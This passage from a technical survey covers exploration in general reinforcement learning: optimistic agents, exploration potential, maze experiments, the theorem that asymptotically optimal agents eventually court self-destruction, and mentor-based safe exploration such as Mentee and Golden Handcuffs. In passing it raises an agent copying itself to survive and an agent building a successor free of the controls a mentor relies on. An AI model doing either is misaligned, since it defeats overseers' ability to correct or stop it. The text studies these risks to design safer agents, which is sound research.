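These agents are deterministic, so they can't be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments. They can fail because an infinite class may always contain favourable hypotheses that haven't been ruled out. In the earlier two-step test, $\beta$ gives a reward of 1/2, and taking $\alpha$ twice may, from some unknown date, unlock a reward of 1 forever. After each failed test, the optimist can still believe that the date is today. With $\gamma = 0.9$, testing has a value of 0.81 under this hypothesis, which is more than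 1/2, so the agent tests again immediately. If the higher reward does not exist, the agent keeps testing forever and receives no reward.

Sunehag and Hutter extend their result to infinite classes that are compact, meaning that finitely many environments can approximate the class to any desired accuracy. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (2015), they also study agents that can keep only a limited number of hypotheses and must plan over a shorter horizon than their designer would like.

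### How much exploration is left to do?

Information gain does not distinguish facts that matter for reward from facts that do not. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of three bandit arms whose rewards are equally noisy, with averages of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. All three arms are equally informative, so an agent that maximizes information gain keeps pulling the third at a constant rate, long after it is clear that the arm is bad.

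Exploration potential measures only the uncertainty that bears on reward:

$$\mathrm{EP}(h_{<t}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\left|V^{\pi^*_\nu}_\nu(h_{<t}) - \hat V^{\pi^*_\nu}(h_{<t})\right| .$$

For each hypothesis $\nu$, this compares the value under $\nu$ of the best policy for $\nu$ with the agent's current estimate $\hat V$ of that policy's value. A Bayesian agent can use the policy's value in the mixture $\xi$ as $\hat V$.

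Suppose an agent always pulls an arm that pays 0.5, and believes there is a 5% chance that an unknown arm always pays 1 and a 95% chance that it always pays 0. In the first case, always pulling the unknown arm is worth 1, but the agent estimates that value at 0.05. The exploration potential is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$, and it never falls because the agent never tries the arm. If the unknown arm could instead pay only 0.4 or 0, the exploration potential would be zero from the start, because the known arm would be best either way.

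Leike shows that exploration potential limits how far the Bayes-optimal policy can be from the best one:

$$V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu \;\le\; \left(V^*_\xi - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\right) + \frac{\mathrm{EP}}{w(\mu \mid h_{<t})} .$$

The term in brackets is the agent's error about its own policy, and this error goes to zero if the agent follows that policy. An agent therefore becomes asymptotically optimal if it explores until the exploration potential goes to zero and gradually switches to exploiting. It can monitor its progress because it can calculate the exploration potential without knowing the true environment.

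Conversely, if an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean across the whole class, its exploration potential goes to zero in probability. This direction requires every environment to have a "strongly unique" optimal policy, meaning that no very different policy comes arbitrarily close to it in value. To see why, suppose the known arm pays 0.5 and the unknown arm pays either 0.5 or 0, with even odds. An agent that always pulls the known arm is optimal in both cases. But if the policy chosen as optimal for the case where both arms pay 0.5 is to pull the unknown arm, the agent's exploration potential stays at $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ forever.

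Leike also tested an agent that always takes the action expected to reduce exploration potential most. After 10,000 steps on a bandit with payout rates of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, the agent had lower regret than a standard upper-confidence-bound method, but not lower than Thompson sampling. It does well on bandits because it concentrates on the most promising arms, but Leike notes that it generally does not exploit well in more complex environments.

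### Tests in small mazes

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter ran several of these agents in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 on each step the agent spent there. Walking over an empty tile gave a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gave −10. The agents could sense only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. Each agent had 50 runs with $\gamma = 0.99$ and planned six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures.

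Thompson sampling earned less than the Bayes-optimal agent, although only Thompson sampling is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons. A Thompson sampler goes to the tile where its sampled hypothesis places the dispenser and waits there until its next sample, which makes its search slow. And if that tile is more than six steps away, the reward is beyond the planning horizon, so the agent does nothing useful. The gap narrowed when both agents planned ten steps ahead and had 100 milliseconds for each action, because Thompson sampling needs less computation.

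The Bayes-optimal agent stopped exploring after about 150 steps. When it also had to learn the layout of the maze, it had more to find out, so it explored more and earned more. In one larger maze with several dispensers, it settled for a poor one and never found a better one.

Among the knowledge-seeking agents, the one that maximizes information gain explored the most. In one run, it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had explored more than 90% of the maze by step 440. When the agents already knew the layout, the surprise-seeking ones stayed at the dispenser once they found it, because only its random payouts could still surprise them.

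In 2019, Cohen and colleagues compared Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling using the same software and settings. All three performed about equally well in 10-by-10-tile mazes. In 20-by-20 mazes, Inq and BayesExp performed similarly and both beat Thompson sampling, which more often sampled a dispenser too far away for its planner.

These experiments provide little evidence about the theorems. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 459 steps, but the agents planned only six or ten steps ahead, and Inq's expeditions could last at most six. Cohen and colleagues point out that exploring a maze well just means visiting new tiles. The mazes therefore do not test the long or precisely timed experiments that separate these agents in theory.

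### The agents compared

Unless the last column names a narrower class, each guarantee covers every computable environment.

| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal agent | When it expects exploring to increase its reward | Strong | Ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states; horizon grows without limit |
| Burst agent | Random actions in bursts of growing length | Weak | Deterministic computable environments; geometric discounting |
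| Information-seeking agent | Always, to learn as much as possible | Accurate predictions about all courses of action; none for reward | True environment in its class |
| BayesExp | Seeks information for a whole horizon if the expected gain exceeds a threshold | Weak | Horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | Acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis for a whole horizon | In mean | Any discount function |
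| Inq | Decides at each step whether to seek information, with a probability that depends on the expected gain | Strong | Bounded horizon; prior with finite entropy |
| AIQI | Random actions with a small fixed probability | Gap eventually stays within a chosen size | Hypotheses include the true distribution of its own future rewards |
| Optimistic agent | Acts on the most favourable hypothesis it has not ruled out | Gap eventually stays below any size, with a probability that the designer can set close to 1 | Finite or compact class; geometric discounting |

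## Why exploring enough leads into traps

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap can satisfy it. In 2016, Leike and colleagues warned of a worse problem, that an asymptotically optimal agent "has to explore all the traps because they might contain ...". Cohen and colleagues turned this remark into a theorem in 2020. Roughly, if an agent is sure to become optimal in every computable environment, then any event it can cause, including its own destruction, eventually happens or moves out of its reach.

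### Why the agent must try everything

Suppose a drone earns 0.5 per step on its usual route, which repeatedly passes a low bridge. It dives under the bridge 20 times, gains nothing, and never dives under it again.

A second environment behaves exactly like the real one until the 21st dive and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. To compute it, a program needs only a program for the real environment, a test for whether the drone has dived, and a counter. A strongly optimal agent must therefore succeed in this environment too. But the drone has the same history in both environments, so it never makes the 21st dive in either. Each time it reaches the bridge in the second environment, its value is 0.5 when it could be 1. The gap between these values keeps returning to 0.5, which contradicts strong optimality.

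The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of dives, so the drone must dive infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues call the general result the "Try Everything" Lemma. It applies to any situation that a program can recognize from the history, any computable deterministic policy, and any number of steps $m$. If the situation keeps recurring, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent will infinitely often follow that policy for $m$ steps from that situation.

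The proof covers plans of several steps by adding one step at a time. Suppose a maneuver takes three actions, and the agent completes it only 20 times but takes the first two actions infinitely often. The agent is then one action away from a 21st completion infinitely often. In a suitable second environment, completing the maneuver a 21st time brings maximal reward forever, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually do it.

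The lemma also holds for agents that randomize. An agent that dives with a probability of at least 1% on every visit never stops diving, so if an agent does stop, its probability of diving again must approach zero. Its value in the second environment then approaches the 0.5 it earns in the real one, so the gap remains.

The argument does require that the real environment leave room for improvement. Cohen and colleagues therefore make a "No Heaven" assumption, which says that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1:

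$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

This still allows the agent to receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value never exceeds $1/1.9 \approx 0.53$. An agent that got nearly maximal reward forever could stop exploring, because no other environment could offer it more. Designers could arrange this on purpose, but Cohen and colleagues point out that doing so would basically freeze the agent's policy. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even when the assumption fails.

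### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem applies to events that stay within the agent's reach. An event is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognizable situation keeps recurring and some computable plan of $k$ steps, started in that situation, would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, where $k$ and $\varepsilon$ are the same every time. Otherwise, the event "becomes inaccessible".

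If destruction is accessible infinitely often, the lemma implies that a strongly optimal agent carries out the destructive plan infinitely often. Its probability of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. If each dive has a 1% chance of wrecking the drone, its probability of surviving is about 0.37 after 100 dives and 0.007 after 500. So, with probability 1, the drone either wrecks itself or loses access to the danger.

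The same proof works for every event, so the drone would also eventually deliver a parcel to any address that stayed within its reach. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that the agent receives zero reward forever, or that its actions no longer affect what it observes. But an agent might first arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine, and on some theories of personal identity it would then survive the loss of the original. The theorem covers even the definition "whatever a particular human would call destruction", because one can in principle describe that person's judgments mathematically.

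Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction has become inaccessible. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing many other abilities. Even a pen gives a person the means, as staff at mental hospitals know. They exempt chess programs, which cannot destroy themselves but nobody would call incapacitated.

The formal condition covers much more than the word suggests. The drone meets it if it loses its rotors, but it also meets it in several cases where it keeps all its abilities:

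- Someone fences off the bridge and removes every other danger.
- The risk keeps falling, say from 1% on the first dive to 0.5% on the second and 0.25% on the third. The drone can then dive forever and survive with a probability of about 98%.
- The drone flies ever farther from the bridge, so that no fixed number of steps is enough to get back. Merely staying away would not help, because the plan can include the flight back.
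- The dangerous moments are rare and follow no pattern that a program could recognize.

Under the theorem, an asymptotically optimal agent could therefore stay alive and capable in a world that becomes safer. But an agent that has any chance of surviving forever by restraint alone, while a fixed risk remains within reach, is not strongly optimal. This result applies, for instance, to the methods in Cohen and colleagues' survey of safe exploration that permit only actions from which the agent can probably return.

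The theorem also does not specify when destruction would occur. If an agent dived with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it would need about 69 dives for an even chance of destruction, which would take roughly $10^{30}$ steps. An agent that explores faster meets the danger sooner, but asymptotic optimality does not determine how fast it explores.

### Agents that need to do well only on average

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem for weakly optimal agents, whose average gap must go to zero. It says that every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. "Regularly" means that the opportunity recurs on a share of all steps that does not shrink to zero. A drone that passes the bridge every 1,000 steps does so regularly, but one that passes it only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not.

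The earlier argument applies directly to a dive that takes a single action. A drone that gave up diving would have a gap of 0.5 on a thousandth of all steps in the second environment, so its average gap could not fall below 0.0005.

The published proof is incomplete for longer plans. It shows that the agent cannot *regularly* be one step from completing a plan that it has given up, but then concludes that the agent can be there only finitely often. Suppose the usual reward is 0.9, $\gamma = 0.9$, and a maneuver takes ten actions, the first nine of which earn no reward. Even if the tenth action brings maximal reward forever, starting the maneuver is worth only $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$, so the agent loses nothing by staying on its route. It would lose something by turning back near the end, but if it gets that far only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its average gap still goes to zero.

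A more direct argument works for plans that would be worth starting. If the usual reward is 0.5, a seven-action maneuver that ends in maximal reward is worth at least $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$, so an agent that had given up the maneuver would have a gap every time it could start one. The weak theorem therefore holds for dangers that one action can trigger, and for longer plans if the agent is patient enough relative to their length.

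Neither theorem covers optimality in mean, the only kind anyone has proved for Thompson sampling in general environments. But similar reasoning applies when a danger is within reach at every step. If there were a 10% chance that the drone dived exactly 20 times and then never again, its expected gap in the second environment would eventually stay at about 0.05 or more.

### Environments that forgive mistakes

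Researchers already knew that no agent can guarantee low regret where traps exist. The heaven and hell example comes from *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000), which also proposed counting a wrong first action as a single wrong decision instead of as the loss of all later reward. Hutter thought this fairer because nobody should be blamed too much for one decision made with too little information. An agent would then count as asymptotically optimal if the share of its decisions that are wrong goes to zero. Later definitions measure the gap in value instead of counting wrong decisions, but they still don't penalize an agent for all the reward lost through an early mistake.

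The two negative results have different causes. Low regret is impossible because an agent may have no way to tell the fatal action from the good one. In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the agent may know which action is dangerous and still have to take it. Leike and Hutter had noticed this about BayesExp, which must explore in ways that it "itself knows to very likely be extremely costly or dangerous". Cohen and colleagues regard their result as the more substantial one, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret and still dooms the agent.

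Most theory avoids traps by assumption. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ways to do this. One is to assume that there are no traps. The other is to divide time into episodes and either reset the agent after each one or compare it only with the best it could do given what happened in earlier episodes. Under this comparison, an agent that enters a trap in episode 3 incurs no regret in episode 4 for having done so. According to Kosoy, algorithms with low regret of this kind in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter.

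In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) put asymptotic optimality in the same category as resets, because all the approaches in that category let later performance make up for any error. They object that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterward.

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, study how forgiving an environment has to be for agents that care about their long-run average reward. They call an environment recoverable if the best average stays attainable after any finite sequence of actions. (Leike and colleagues use the same name for a different, discounted condition.) They call it value-stable if, in addition, the reward lost in recovering from $k$ bad actions grows more slowly than $k$. An endless corridor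 with a reward only at its entrance is recoverable but not value-stable, because an agent that has walked 10,000 steps away needs 10,000 steps to return.

For any countable class of value-stable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct a policy that attains the best average in each. If the environments are merely recoverable, some policy's average still comes arbitrarily close to the best infinitely often, though it may keep dropping away. For environments where an agent may be unable to recover from its mistakes, they fall back on a worst-case target, which is the lowest value the best policy could be left with after any history. In the heaven and hell example, this target is 0, and every policy meets it.

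Ergodic decision processes are value-stable, which is why assuming ergodicity is so convenient. If the agent can always get back from any state, no state counts as destruction, and the agent loses only time by trying everything. Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes ergodicity a more dangerous simplification than most. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but one designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in a real one, because its design assumes that catastrophic failure is impossible.

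### Which standard should an agent meet?

One response to the theorem is that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous forever. A strongly optimal agent in his position would have had to jump. *Musings on Exploration* argues more bluntly that endless exploration guarantees catastrophe wherever there are irreversible traps. Its examples of actions not worth exploring are launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when already near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. It adds that AIXI always expects its own policy to do better than the same policy with extra exploration.

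Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, asked Cohen why the paper did not recommend Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. Cohen replied that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so Bayes-optimality alone gives little guidance. A Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing guarantees that it strikes the right balance. Cohen therefore still saw a use for "parents" who steer the agent towards situations where learning and safety conflict less, an idea that the paper develops into an agent called Mentee.

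A small example shows how the two standards differ. An agent earns 0.5 per step and believes that pulling a lever will destroy it with probability 0.01, bring maximal reward forever with probability 0.001, and otherwise do nothing. Pulling the lever lowers its expected value by about $0.01 \times 0.5 - 0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.0045$, so the Bayes-optimal agent leaves it alone. If these probabilities rest on good evidence, that is clearly right, because among 1,000 such agents, pulling would destroy about ten and reward one. But if they come mostly from the prior, as in the extreme case of a dogmatic prior, another prior could reverse them, and the agent would pull.

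Asymptotic optimality does not depend on the prior in this way. If the lever stays within reach, a strongly optimal agent eventually pulls it whatever the probabilities are, unless it reaches nearly maximal reward. This independence made the criterion attractive. It also makes the criterion unsafe, because an agent that must succeed whatever its prior cannot use its prior to rule out a danger.

The agent is reckless partly because its class is so large. The lemma works only if the agent takes seriously worlds where the 21st dive brings endless reward, or the 22nd, and so on. One might reasonably exclude such worlds, just as people assume that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, and an agent with a narrower class need not try everything. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. That seems right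 for the lever, whose effects need not break any known law, but the theorem does not cover an agent with such a narrow class.

In 2015, Leike and Hutter doubted that even weak asymptotic optimality was a good criterion, and they left open what a good one would be. Cohen and colleagues know of no formal standard between asymptotic optimality and merely matching a benchmark such as a mentor.

Having a mentor to ask does not by itself remove the difficulty. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without further assumptions, any algorithm either queries the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

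### Whether something is a trap depends on the hypotheses

Whether an agent succeeds in every environment of a class also depends on how one divides its uncertainty into uncertainty about the environment and chance within it. The long comment below *Musings on Exploration* illustrates this with the earlier example of actions A and B, which lead to heaven with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5. Always choosing A has zero regret if the example is a single environment with random outcomes. If each combination of outcomes is a separate deterministic environment, and the outcomes are independent, the same policy has an expected regret of $0.15m$ after $m$ steps, because 15% of the time only B leads to heaven. Its expected reward is $0.7m$ in both cases.

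The comment gives two examples from physics. In the first, quantum events may be truly random or exactly predictable from a deeper theory, and a strategy that is optimal for someone who knows only quantum theory could look suicidal to someone who knows the deeper theory. In the second, which is hypothetical, the only escape from the heat death of the universe is a controlled collapse of the vacuum, and nobody can predict the outcome without experiments that might set off an uncontrolled collapse. Humanity faces a trap if each possible kind of vacuum is a separate hypothesis, but if some theory assigns probabilities to the different kinds, there is a well-defined best strategy, even though it may end in disaster.

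Asymptotic optimality is likewise relative to the class of environments. If the class contains only the mixture $\xi$, the Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal in it by definition and never has to take an action it considers unwise. The agent has to try everything only when each computable environment counts separately, however small its weight. Redrawing the hypotheses can therefore change what the drone must do to meet the criterion, though a dive still has a 1% chance of wrecking it.

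## Letting a mentor do the exploring

An agent can learn about a dangerous action without choosing to try it itself if a mentor who understands the danger sometimes acts in its place. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising a child. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child could break an arm but not their neck, until the child can tell which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

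In the theory, the agent can hand control to a mentor for one or more steps, and it observes what the mentor does and what follows. The difficulty is deciding when to do so. An agent that always deferred would use up the mentor's time and never do better than the mentor.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues' agent for general environments, Mentee, normally takes the Bayes-optimal action. It has one prior over computable environments and another over the policies that the mentor might be following, and it updates the second only when the mentor acts. At each step it defers with probability

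$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m}\sum_{k<m}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,G_{m,k}\right\},$$

where $G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of the mentor's actions, and $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The rule resembles Inq's, but Inq explores wherever it expects to learn most, while Mentee explores only by letting the mentor act. If the mentor never flies a drone under a low bridge, Mentee's exploration never includes that dive.

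Suppose the mentor always pulls one arm, and Mentee initially considers every payout rate for that arm equally likely. Mentee expects 0.28 bits of information from the first pull, but only 0.06 bits from another pull after five wins and five losses. With $\eta = 1$, the one-step part of the deferral probability falls from 0.14 to 0.03.

Cohen and colleagues prove two results for agents with a bounded horizon, provided that both priors have finite entropy and include the truth. With probability 1, the deferral probability goes to zero, and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor:

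$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \left[V^{\pi_M}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_h}_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0 ,$$

where $\pi_M$ is Mentee's policy and $\pi_h$ is the mentor's. As with Inq, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so Mentee's predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate, as do those about its own. Since it chooses the policy with the highest predicted value, it cannot keep doing worse than the mentor.

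As in asymptotic optimality, both values start from the position Mentee has reached, so the theorem still holds if Mentee has wrecked the drone. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee is safe only while exploring, and that poor generalization could lead to its destruction while it exploits.

For example, suppose Mentee faces the earlier lever but assigns a probability of 0.02, instead of 0.001, to it giving maximal reward forever. Pulling the lever then raises Mentee's expected value by 0.005, so Mentee pulls it without asking, despite a 1% chance of being destroyed. The mentor never touches the lever, so deferring would teach Mentee nothing about it, and the deferral rule gives Mentee no reason to hand over control.

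The mentor does not have to be close to optimal or even able to recognize danger. Cohen and colleagues expect people to avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because those sequences are complex and unfamiliar. They recommend letting the mentor block risky actions instead of exploring for the agent if the mentor can reliably recognize those actions as they arise, because blocking interferes less with the agent.

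### A maze with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 maze. Each tile had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, and the same probability of containing a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The nearest dispenser was at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

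Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. It deferred to its mentor on 0.067 ± 0.025 of the steps. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps. Mentee outperformed its mentor because it remembered where the dispensers were and returned to them, although the mentor sometimes led it away again.

The test favoured Mentee, because only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were. The prior also discouraged Mentee from taking risks on its own. It gave each tile equal chances of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Even if every tile without a trap gave a reward of 1, an unknown tile would have an expected reward of −6.75 per step, so a Bayes-optimal agent had good reason to stay on familiar tiles. The experiment therefore shows that a knowledgeable mentor helps a cautious agent, but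 it does not test what happens when the agent's own beliefs make a trap look attractive.

### Acting only as the mentor might act

Kosoy's guarantee for delegative reinforcement learning does count the loss from entering a trap, because it measures regret from the start against the optimal policy. But it assumes finitely many states and actions and a finite number $N$ of hypotheses.

The mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, must be "ε-sane", meaning that the mentor never takes an action that lowers the best attainable long-run value, and in every state takes some long-run optimal action with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. On a bandit, where no action does lasting harm, a mentor who picks arms at random can qualify, so always delegating does not guarantee low regret.

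Each hypothesis pairs a possible environment with a possible policy for the mentor, so the agent can learn which actions are safe from what the mentor does. The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling:

1. It draws a hypothesis and follows the optimal policy for it over a fixed interval.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers.
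3. If so, it takes the action itself. Otherwise it delegates the step and updates its beliefs on what the mentor does.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

In the heaven and hell example, a sane mentor always opens with $\beta$ in the first environment and with $\alpha$ in the second. Neither action is safe under both hypotheses, so the agent delegates. This single delegation takes the agent to heaven and reveals which environment it is in.

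The last step of the algorithm lets the agent take calculated risks without having to delegate every time it can imagine a remote danger. This step also creates a small probability that the agent discards the true hypothesis and then acts unsafely.

Kosoy's bound on regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the bound on the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For a discount factor of $\gamma = 1 - 10^{-8}$, these terms are 0.01 and 100. But both bounds also include a factor that grows as $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, which raises the regret bound above 1 and makes it useless unless the agent is far more patient. The result also applies to a series of increasingly patient agents, each tuned to its own discount factor, not to a single agent over time.

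Earlier versions required more from the mentor. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent also has to learn what the reward is, the optimal action had to be the mentor's most likely choice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxed this requirement for agents that can observe their reward. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents the mentor as protection against both traps and "Bayesian paranoia", the unfounded fear that a dogmatic prior produces. If an agent believes that lifting its left arm leads to hell, a mentor can refute the belief by lifting that arm.

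Delegation may also help with hypotheses that predict well until a critical moment and then make manipulative predictions. A comment below *Musings on Exploration* points out that a delegating agent would hand control to the mentor at that moment. Kosoy's algorithm delegates then if the hypotheses disagree about whether the mentor might take the action in question.

### Weaker learners that prepare the way

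In an online discussion, Kosoy has also suggested a condition on the environment that would let learners discover traps before reaching them. It involves a series of learners $A_0, A_1, A_2, \dots$, each more powerful than the last. The weakest, $A_0$, falls into traps only at a small rate $\varepsilon_0$ and runs for a time $T_0$ short enough that $\varepsilon_0T_0$ is far below 1. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of falling into a trap at each step gives a total risk of about 1% over 10,000 steps. After learning from what $A_0$ observed, $A_1$ also rarely falls into traps, and so on. Kosoy's example of such a series is evolution, then humanity, then individuals or small groups.

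Another participant objected that most species have gone extinct, and that humanity cannot learn to prevent nuclear war by trial and error. Kosoy replied that people already know enough from earlier stages to see that nuclear war is a bad idea without starting one. The condition is meant to describe environments where earlier stages consistently provide this kind of knowledge.

Kosoy recognized that the condition has little content unless something limits $A_0$. If some algorithm can learn a class of environments safely, the class automatically satisfies the condition with that algorithm as $A_0$. Limiting $A_0$'s computing power might give the condition more content. The condition would also have to exclude cases like heaven and hell, where nothing that happens before the fatal choice helps. The other participant thought that an agent should not rule such cases out, and should give up asymptotic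 optimality instead.

### Golden handcuffs

A mentee's beliefs can make an untested action look attractive. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent, introduced in 2020, addresses this by planning for bad cases among its models of the world. It uses a form of Thompson sampling to decide when to ask a mentor. In the limit it does as well as its mentor, but Cohen and Hutter did not bound how long this takes.

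Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent achieves a similar effect more simply. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, trying something new could, by its own beliefs, lower its rewards far more than raise them.

Suppose $L = 1{,}000$ and the agent earns 0.8 per step. A new action would earn −1,000 per step forever with probability $p$, and 1 per step forever otherwise. Its expected reward per step is $1 - 1{,}001p$, so the agent declines it if $p$ is above about 0.0002.

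A mentor takes control in two situations:

- If the predicted value of the agent's best plan is −1 or lower, a mentor takes the next step. With $L = 1{,}000$, this happens whenever that plan has a probability of at least about 0.002 of leading to −1,000 forever.
- At step $t$, a randomly chosen mentor also takes over with probability $t^{-1/3}$, for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the random rule gives mentors control for about 19% of the time around step one million and 3% around step one billion. The safety rule applies on only a limited number of steps in total, at most

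$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

in expectation. The agent may take extremely long to become confident that it will never see a negative reward. Cohen and Hutter had shown that such confidence can grow more slowly than any computable function. But the safety rule depends mainly on rewards in the near future, and the agent becomes confident about those much sooner.

### How well the handcuffed agent learns

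Ebtekar and Cohen describe their agent as having regret of order $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ against its best mentor over $T$ steps, for any $\epsilon > 0$. The bound applies to the number of steps on which the agent's value is noticeably below the best mentor's. The sum of the squared gaps in value grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\ln T$, so the sum of the gaps themselves grows no faster than about $T^{5/6}$.

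As with Mentee, these gaps are measured from the agent's own position at each step, so the result does not bound the total reward lost since the start.

The bound also becomes much weaker as $L$ grows, because its main term is proportional to $(L+2)^2$. With $L = 1{,}000$, a single mentor and a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ for the true environment, the bound on the squared gaps is uninformative for about the first $10^{25}$ steps. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

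### What the handcuffs prevent

The safety result concerns any event $E$ that a program can recognize from the history. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the reference machine, the agent never brings about $E$ on its own before a mentor has done so.

The proof uses the fact that the universal prior gives weight to every danger that is simple to describe. Some of its programs reproduce everything seen so far and then give $-L$ forever once $E$ first happens. Describing $E$ takes $K(E)$ bits, so these programs have a combined weight of roughly $2^{-K(E)}$ or more. If $L$ is large enough, that weight pulls the predicted value after $E$ below −1. The agent acts for itself only if some action keeps the value above −1, and it chooses the best such action, so it does not choose one that causes $E$.

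These programs resemble the hell in a dogmatic prior, but they punish any simple event that has not happened before rather than departures from one chosen policy. The punishment gets weaker each time the event happens. If $L$ is 100 times the required minimum, mentors must have caused $E$ nine times before the agent can cause it on its own. If the mentors are short programs, $E$ can be "an action that no mentor would take", and the agent then never takes such an action.

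The protection requires a very large $L$. Setting $L$ to 1,000 covers only events for which $K(E)+C$ is below 10 bits. Covering events of up to 30 bits would require an $L$ of about a billion, and a program that recognizes a damaged drone in camera images would probably be far longer than 30 bits. A larger $L$ protects against more events but weakens the learning guarantee.

The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad. The handcuffs rule out disasters, but they also rule out good results that are simple to describe and require more skill than any mentor has. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor could be unable to stop even after taking control of the original agent. Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested the agent in experiments, and its universal prior is incomputable.

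### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can approach its mentor's total reward, measured from a common starting point, even when there are infinitely many states and some mistakes are irreversible. They point out that the reward guarantees in Cohen and colleagues' work on mentors do not count the effects of earlier errors.

The agent can fully observe its state, which is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions. It never sees its reward and learns only from the actions the mentor takes when asked. Since it may never see the same state twice, it has to generalize from similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which limits how much can go wrong when the agent copies an action from a nearby state:

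$$\left\|P(s,\pi_h(s)) - P(s,\pi_h(s'))\right\|_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \Lambda\,\|s-s'\| .$$

The left side is the largest difference in the probability of any set of next states between taking the mentor's action for $s$ and the mentor's action for $s'$, and $\Lambda$ is a fixed constant. For instance, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually suit a similar 3.1 mm spot.

A learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do in the current state. The agent follows the prediction if it has a record of the mentor taking that action in a state within distance $T^{-1/(n+1)}$ of the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and records it. To improve the predictions, it also occasionally asks at random.

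The total risk of disaster has to be small, not just the risk per step. A one-in-a-million risk at each step amounts to a 63% chance of disaster over a million steps. Plaut and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn, an agent of this kind can make its total chance of disaster approach the mentor's while asking the mentor less and less often.

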